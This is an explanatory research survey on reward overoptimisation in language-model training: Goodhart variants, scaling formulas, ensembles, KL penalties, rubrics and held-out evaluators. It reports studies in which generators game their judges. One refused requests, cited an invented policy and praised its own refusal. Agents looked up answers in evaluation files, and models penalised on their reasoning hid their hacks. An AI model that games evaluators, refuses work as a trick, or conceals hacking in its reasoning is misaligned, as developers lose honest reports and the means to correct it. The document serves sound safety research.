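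Heavy tails also mean that a generator can get a high average score while hardly changing. Suppose it writes normally 999 times out of 1,000, and the other time it writes something the evaluator overrates by a million points. Its average score rises by 1,000 points, but its average quality barely changes. A limit on KL divergence wouldn't reliably prevent this.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, when quality has a fixed maximum. They estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality, keeping less than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, roughly the selectivity of best-of-7. These are pessimistic figures for one kind of error. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores go mostly to exceptional answers, and the score becomes a better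 guide as selection gets stricter.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They also searched for token strings with extreme scores, but the highest score they found was only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. The chat model was so unlikely to write that string that making it do so 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13.4, as much as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers, and would raise the average score by about 0.02.

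This evidence is limited because the test covered two fairly small models and measured their scores, not their errors. A better search might also have found higher scores. Still, the evidence suggests that rare, enormous errors are not the usual reason for a decline.

### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed errors can also make quality fall if their distribution depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores answers perfectly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of, say, 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality.

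Average quality is 0.74 among answers that score at least 1, 0.57 among those that score at least 2, and 0.32 among those that score at least 4. An answer whose quality is 4 or more occurs about once in 30,000 draws, so nearly all the answers that score that high are mediocre ones whose scores were raised by a large error. As the threshold rises further, average quality slowly climbs towards 1, because the better mediocre answers need a smaller error to reach it. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly state that the average tends to 0, but their point that it does not improve without limit still holds.

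The result is worse if the evaluator makes its most extreme errors on the worst answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimisation can then lower quality without limit, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality.

A more familiar problem is that an evaluator can learn a rule that works for ordinary answers but fails outside their range. Suppose people value extra length up to 300 words and then increasingly dislike it, so that an answer of L hundred words has a quality of 6L − L². An evaluator trained on answers of 50 to 150 words might learn the straight line 4L + 1.

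| Length in words | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 150 | 6.75 | 7 |
| 300 | 9 | 13 |
| 600 | 0 | 25 |

The evaluator is wrong by at most a quarter of a point within its training range. Optimising against it first improves the answers and then makes them worse. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

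An evaluator may also reward something that people dislike in any amount. Suppose it gives extra points for confident claims, even unsupported ones, and readers find the unsupported ones annoying. At first, a generator can raise its score by correcting its mistakes, which readers welcome. Once it has corrected them, it may only be able to raise its score further by adding unsupported claims, which readers dislike.

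### The variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with a text evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | The best of 100 answers gains 2.5 in score but 1.8 in quality |
| Extremal | The relationship between score and quality changes at extreme scores | Length stops being a sign of quality beyond 300 words |
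| Causal | Optimisation changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the proxy | A generator writes text designed to manipulate its judge |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The regressional variant seems the easiest to deal with, because a developer who knows the size of the errors can discount the score, as in the formula above. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in typical outputs. Heavy-tailed errors don't fit neatly into either category, because they are random, as in the regressional variant, but can eliminate the entire gain.

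El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify the effects of Goodhart's law by severity, calling it "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach to errors that are not independent of quality.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues treats manipulating evaluators as an established form of reward hacking.

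### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

Researchers had often seen optimisation against a reward model go too far but had rarely measured it carefully, because that takes a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold evaluator, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

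They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The gold score, measured from the original generator's average, closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

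The coefficient α mainly determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards.

Here is the best-of-n curve for the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.3:

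| n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 180,000 | 3.33 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β = 1.67, or about n = 43, where it reaches α²/4β = 0.83. (One caption in the paper mislabels α/2β as the maximum score.) It falls back to zero at d = α/β = 3.33, while the proxy's score would keep rising roughly in proportion to d. With these coefficients, the first four answers provide almost three quarters of the possible gain. Going from 16 answers to 43 adds very little, so a developer who isn't sure where the peak is loses almost nothing by stopping early.

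Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much the two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy stops tracking quality at extreme scores, because independent, normally distributed errors can't produce a decline. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that the proxies' errors depended on quality, though they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

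### What a bigger evaluator or more data changes

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so only β reflected the benefit of a larger proxy.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

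A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. If K is the KL divergence allowed and M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the gain is roughly proportional to

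√(the smaller of K and log M)

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in their model the data gives no information about any other answer. No method can do better than picking the best of those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If K is much larger than log M, the generator can move further than the data can usefully guide it.

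Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. If the proportionality were exact, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise the best possible gain by only about a quarter.

### When the gold standard is also a model

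In both experiments a model took the place of people, and that model can also misjudge answers, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among the generator's answers. From 10 answers it chose "A sponge", which is correct and received a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it chose a description of a tornado, which received −0.34. From 30,000 it chose an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, which received 0.55, a higher gold score than the correct answer.

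An average over many questions is more reliable than a score on one. But an optimised generator can exploit errors that the proxy has learned from the gold evaluator, and the gold score will then rise too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold labels and what people actually want, so real quality could start to fall earlier than their curves suggest. Their formulas are good evidence for the general shape of the curve, but a developer can't use their coefficients to decide when to stop optimising against a different evaluator.

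### Does a more accurate evaluator make a better target?

For best-of-n, a more accurate evaluator usually helps. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so an evaluator that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 evaluators on a benchmark where the task is mostly to find the one good answer among four. It also had each evaluator choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, including mathematics and programming. The two sets of results correlated at 0.87. However, a high correlation is easier to achieve when evaluators range widely in ability, as these did, and best-of-16 is fairly mild optimisation.

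In reinforcement learning, the distances between scores matter too. Suppose a generator often writes three answers. From worst to best, evaluator A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and evaluator B scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. A ranks them correctly, while B swaps the top two. But the algorithm learns from how far each score is above or below the average, so A's scores barely change the generator, whereas B's quickly make it less likely to write the worst answer.

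In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the spread of these scores reward variance. They prove that training is slow when reward variance is low, however accurate the evaluator is. To test this, they trained a small generator against several evaluators, with scores put on a common scale. One evaluator ranked answers exactly as the gold evaluator did, but its scores were closer together. The generator improved more slowly with this evaluator than with others that ranked only about two thirds of the generator's answer pairs correctly.

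After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in the gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a handful of evaluators and one was designed to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the generator. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because with an inaccurate evaluator the gold score levels off sooner and may then fall.

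The choice of answers used to measure accuracy also matters. One of the evaluators ranked 76% of pairs correctly on a standard dataset but only 59% on answers from the generator it was going to train. Razin and colleagues found that evaluators with this pattern worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Because reward variance also depends on the generator, the best evaluator for one generator may be a poor choice for another.

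Malik and colleagues used 17 evaluators for reinforcement learning. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but evaluators scoring from about 50 to 69 produced similarly good generators. The exceptions were evaluators built from a different line of models than the generator, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but barely improved the generator. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), an earlier study, found that among the best evaluators, higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to go with worse training results.

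The most recent evidence comes from creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, generators trained against the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak score from a larger gold evaluator.

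In one run with a reasoning judge, the generator's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold evaluator would be expected to rate the peak version above the final one about 85% of the time. At the same stage of training, a generator trained with the untrained version of that judge was rated 542, although the untrained judge was right on only 60% of the test pairs and the trained judge on 83%. A developer who looked only at the final ratings would have concluded that training the judge had done harm, even though stopping the generator's training earlier would have produced a much better generator.

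The comparison between the two types of judge is less certain. Raychev and colleagues trained them with different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The gold evaluator answers immediately, so it may share weaknesses with the judges that do the same. A limited follow-up with a different gold evaluator was inconclusive.

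## Which precautions keep a score meaningful during optimisation?

Developers can't tell from the training score when optimisation has gone too far, because the score often keeps rising after quality has peaked. They therefore need other evidence of quality, or an evaluator that is harder to exploit. The precautions researchers have tested all have limits, usually because the precaution shares a weakness with the evaluator it is meant to check.

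### A held-out evaluator

A held-out evaluator scores the generator's outputs but is not used to train the generator or choose among those outputs. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the generator is probably exploiting the training evaluator.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against written criteria. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. Claude cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer. On the medical questions, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28%, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak by step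 600.

The gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence on its own, because Claude may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Claude's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited. These suggested that template-like answers were the cause.

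A held-out evaluator should not be trained on the same data as the evaluator used for optimisation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured their results with a large reward model trained on the same human preferences as the smaller reward models they optimised against. They also used PaLM 2, a general model not trained on those preferences, and found more overoptimisation.

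A generator can fool even a separately built judge. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one generator learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy and praise its own refusal. This earned high scores from the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, and from GPT-4.1 on a popular benchmark, where the generator won about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Both judges are OpenAI models, so they may share more weaknesses than judges from different companies would.

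A held-out evaluator also becomes less independent each time it influences a decision. A developer who saves 50 checkpoints (copies of the generator from different stages of training) and keeps the one with the best held-out score is running a best-of-50 search against that evaluator. The final result then needs a measurement that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

The same applies to the human labels used to tune a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software repositories until the judge agreed with 80% of the human labels. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed with 51.9%. If the 54 include the original 15 and each has one label, the judge matched the label on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

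### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty discourages the generator from moving far from where it started. For each answer, the algorithm uses

training reward = evaluator's score − β × ln(answer's probability now / its original probability)

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times more likely loses 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.3 points. The average penalty over the generator's answers is β times the KL divergence.

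The penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a design much like that of Gao and colleagues. With a single evaluator, they needed a penalty weight of β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and the generator ended up significantly worse than with better precautions.

Liu and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking when the judges answered without reasoning first. A heavier penalty might have worked, but it would also have allowed less improvement.

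A KL penalty can even make cheating harder to detect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication of an earlier experiment, models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the task. One guess is that such reasoning is closer to what the original model would have written.

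Early stopping means ending training when quality peaks, or going back to the checkpoint where it did. It can be very effective. In the science experiment by Yang and colleagues, the largest model's held-out score peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% over the last 200 steps.

But the developer has to be able to see the peak. Liu and colleagues' experiment had no peak, because the gold score rose steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps, when the generators had apparently learned to fool the judge. A sudden jump in a held-out score is therefore as good a reason to read the answers as a fall is.

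### Ensembles of evaluators

An ensemble combines the scores of several evaluators, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine them: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose five evaluators score two answers as follows:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
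|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

One evaluator's extreme score is enough to give X the higher average. Y scores higher under the other two methods because they are conservative when the evaluators disagree.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold evaluator. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They used the small models to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average single evaluator, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two conservative methods of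 combining them did not.

In reinforcement learning, the conservative methods alone reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to these methods eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single evaluator needed a penalty 20 times as large.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real preference data. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

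This diversity made the ensembles more useful. When best-of-n was used to choose summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summaries beat the original generator's 85.3% of the time with a single evaluator, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five different runs. However, pretraining five models is expensive, and most developers can only vary the fine-tuning.

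Members of each ensemble still shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about 50% of answers were in list form, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the generator was optimised for summary quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was optimised for factual accuracy. The ensemble's members all rewarded these changes, so a conservative method had little disagreement to penalise.

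*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as quality plus bias plus noise. An ensemble averages out independent errors but keeps the bias its members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with shared bias grows, the generator trained on it approaches the one that is optimal for the biased average. The random label errors in Coste and colleagues' experiment didn't favor any particular kind of answer, which may be why their ensembles looked so effective.

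### Retraining the evaluator

Optimisation leads the generator towards answers that the evaluator has never been tested on. After each round of training, people can label a sample of the generator's latest answers, and developers can then retrain the evaluator on them. In the earlier example, the evaluator learned from answers of 50 to 150 words and gave a 600-word answer a score of 25, although its quality was 0. A few labelled answers of that length would have exposed the mistake.

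Each round of retraining corrects only the faults that appear in the new labels, and the generator may then find others. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that evaluators and generators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. The risk is probably greatest when another model provides the labels, because that model can miss the same fault every time.

Rewriting an LLM judge's prompt is an easier option, but it doesn't always fix a fault, even a known one. Liu and colleagues had already added rules against the tricks they saw in preliminary experiments. They then tried several prompts aimed specifically at the invented policies, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect the trick.

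After retraining an evaluator, developers need to rescore old answers before they compare results, as with any change of evaluator. They also need to keep some human labels out of the retraining data so that they have independent data for testing the new evaluator.

### Rewards based on rubrics

When a generator is trained with a rubric, its reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as satisfied. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect graders, reports that one checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better generators. Rubrics written using reference answers also trained better generators, which scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for those trained with rubrics written without them.

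Rubrics did not prevent reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Giving judges a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each request raised their agreement with that model (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.42 to 0.61 for an untrained judge and from 0.88 to 0.90 for a fine-tuned one. Generators trained against the fine-tuned judge with rubrics still reached high training scores while their gold scores fell.

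A generator can exploit a rubric by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met, or by meeting every criterion and still writing a bad answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these problems by using a panel of three leading models as held-out judges. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but judges without a rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A held-out judge that uses the training rubric would miss this, so at least one check should compare whole answers without the rubric.

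Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable. For the largest model, ignoring about half of the criteria raised the average held-out score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science.

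The method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better generator than continuing to train with the method.

Leaving out criteria at random works less well when a rubric contains duplicates. If two criteria both ask for clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested leaving out similar criteria together, which improved the held-out scores further.

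### Checks that need no learned judgement

Some checks follow a fixed rule, so a confident tone does not affect their result. A program can run code against tests, confirm that a booking exists in a database or count the words in an answer. Simple counts can also expose habits that learned evaluators reward. Eisenstein and colleagues used a text-matching rule to detect a rise in lists that their ensembles had missed.

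*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes another case where a simple count might have helped. An automatic optimiser was rewriting an agent's instructions to raise its score from a judge that gave extra weight to certain keywords. The optimiser made the agent start every explanation with the same uninformative preamble full of those keywords, and the score rose. A program that looks for repeated passages could have flagged the preamble immediately.

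Fixed rules can also be exploited. In early runs of the same project, agents could look up the answers in files of earlier evaluation results, which would defeat even an exact comparison with the correct answer. Rules also cover only what someone has thought to check, so a generator that faces a word limit may replace padding with unsupported claims.

A check that is too expensive or risky to run on every answer, such as one that would issue a real refund, can still help calibrate a judge. When Quinn and colleagues fitted their rubric to the true outcomes of customer-service conversations, its agreement with those outcomes rose from 65.4% to 76.9% on the conversations used to select it. But on new conversations, its advantage over a generic rubric was not statistically significant.

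### Keeping a signal out of training

A warning sign can lose its value if training penalises it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

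The 61% refers to the frequency of certain words, not the number of hacks the model discussed. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

In the passage Cheng quotes, Google does not say what kind of evaluator applied the penalty, so this may not be a case of optimisation against a learned evaluator. The risk is the same either way, because the model can satisfy the penalty by changing what it writes instead of what it does. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic ("CoT" means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). Redwood warns that after such accidents, developers might see bad behaviour and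 wrongly conclude that it was unintentional.

Developers who want to use written reasoning as a warning sign should monitor it without rewarding or penalising it. They can also use an auditor that is independent of the reward. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and generators learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs.

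### Periodic human comparison

People can notice problems that no one has written a rule for. Liu and colleagues read 100 of their generator's answers and found the same trick in all of them, although two LLM judges had rated such answers highly. Reading a small sample can reveal a fault this common, but measuring a gradual change in quality takes many more judgements.

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. Two evaluators score its answers to 2,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and people compare 200 of the answers with the original generator's, without ties. These are invented results:

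| Step | Training score | Held-out score | Human win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% (by definition) |
| 100 | 61 | 57 | 58% |
| 200 | 70 | 62 | 64% |
| 300 | 77 | 63 | 65% |
| 400 | 83 | 61 | 60% |
| 500 | 88 | 55 | 51% |

The developer should stop and go back to step 300. By step 500, the training score has risen another 11 points, but people hardly prefer the new answers to the original ones.

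The developer could not locate the peak from the human results alone. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points. If people judge separate samples, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the fall from 65% to 60% could easily be chance, while the fall from 65% to 51% probably isn't. The developer would need well over 700 comparisons per checkpoint to detect a true five-point fall reliably.

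The held-out score is more precise because it covers 2,000 answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.45, so the two-point fall after step 300 is unlikely to be chance. The human comparisons help confirm that the fall reflects worse answers rather than a quirk of the held-out evaluator. If the held-out score had risen to 70 by step 500 while the human win rate fell to 51%, the developer should have trusted the human comparisons and investigated the evaluator.

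Step 200 would also be a reasonable choice, because its results are almost as good and the generator has had less time to learn the evaluator's weaknesses. The developer should take the published win rate from a new set of human comparisons, whichever checkpoint they keep. The 65% is probably slightly too high, because the developer chose that checkpoint partly for its good result.
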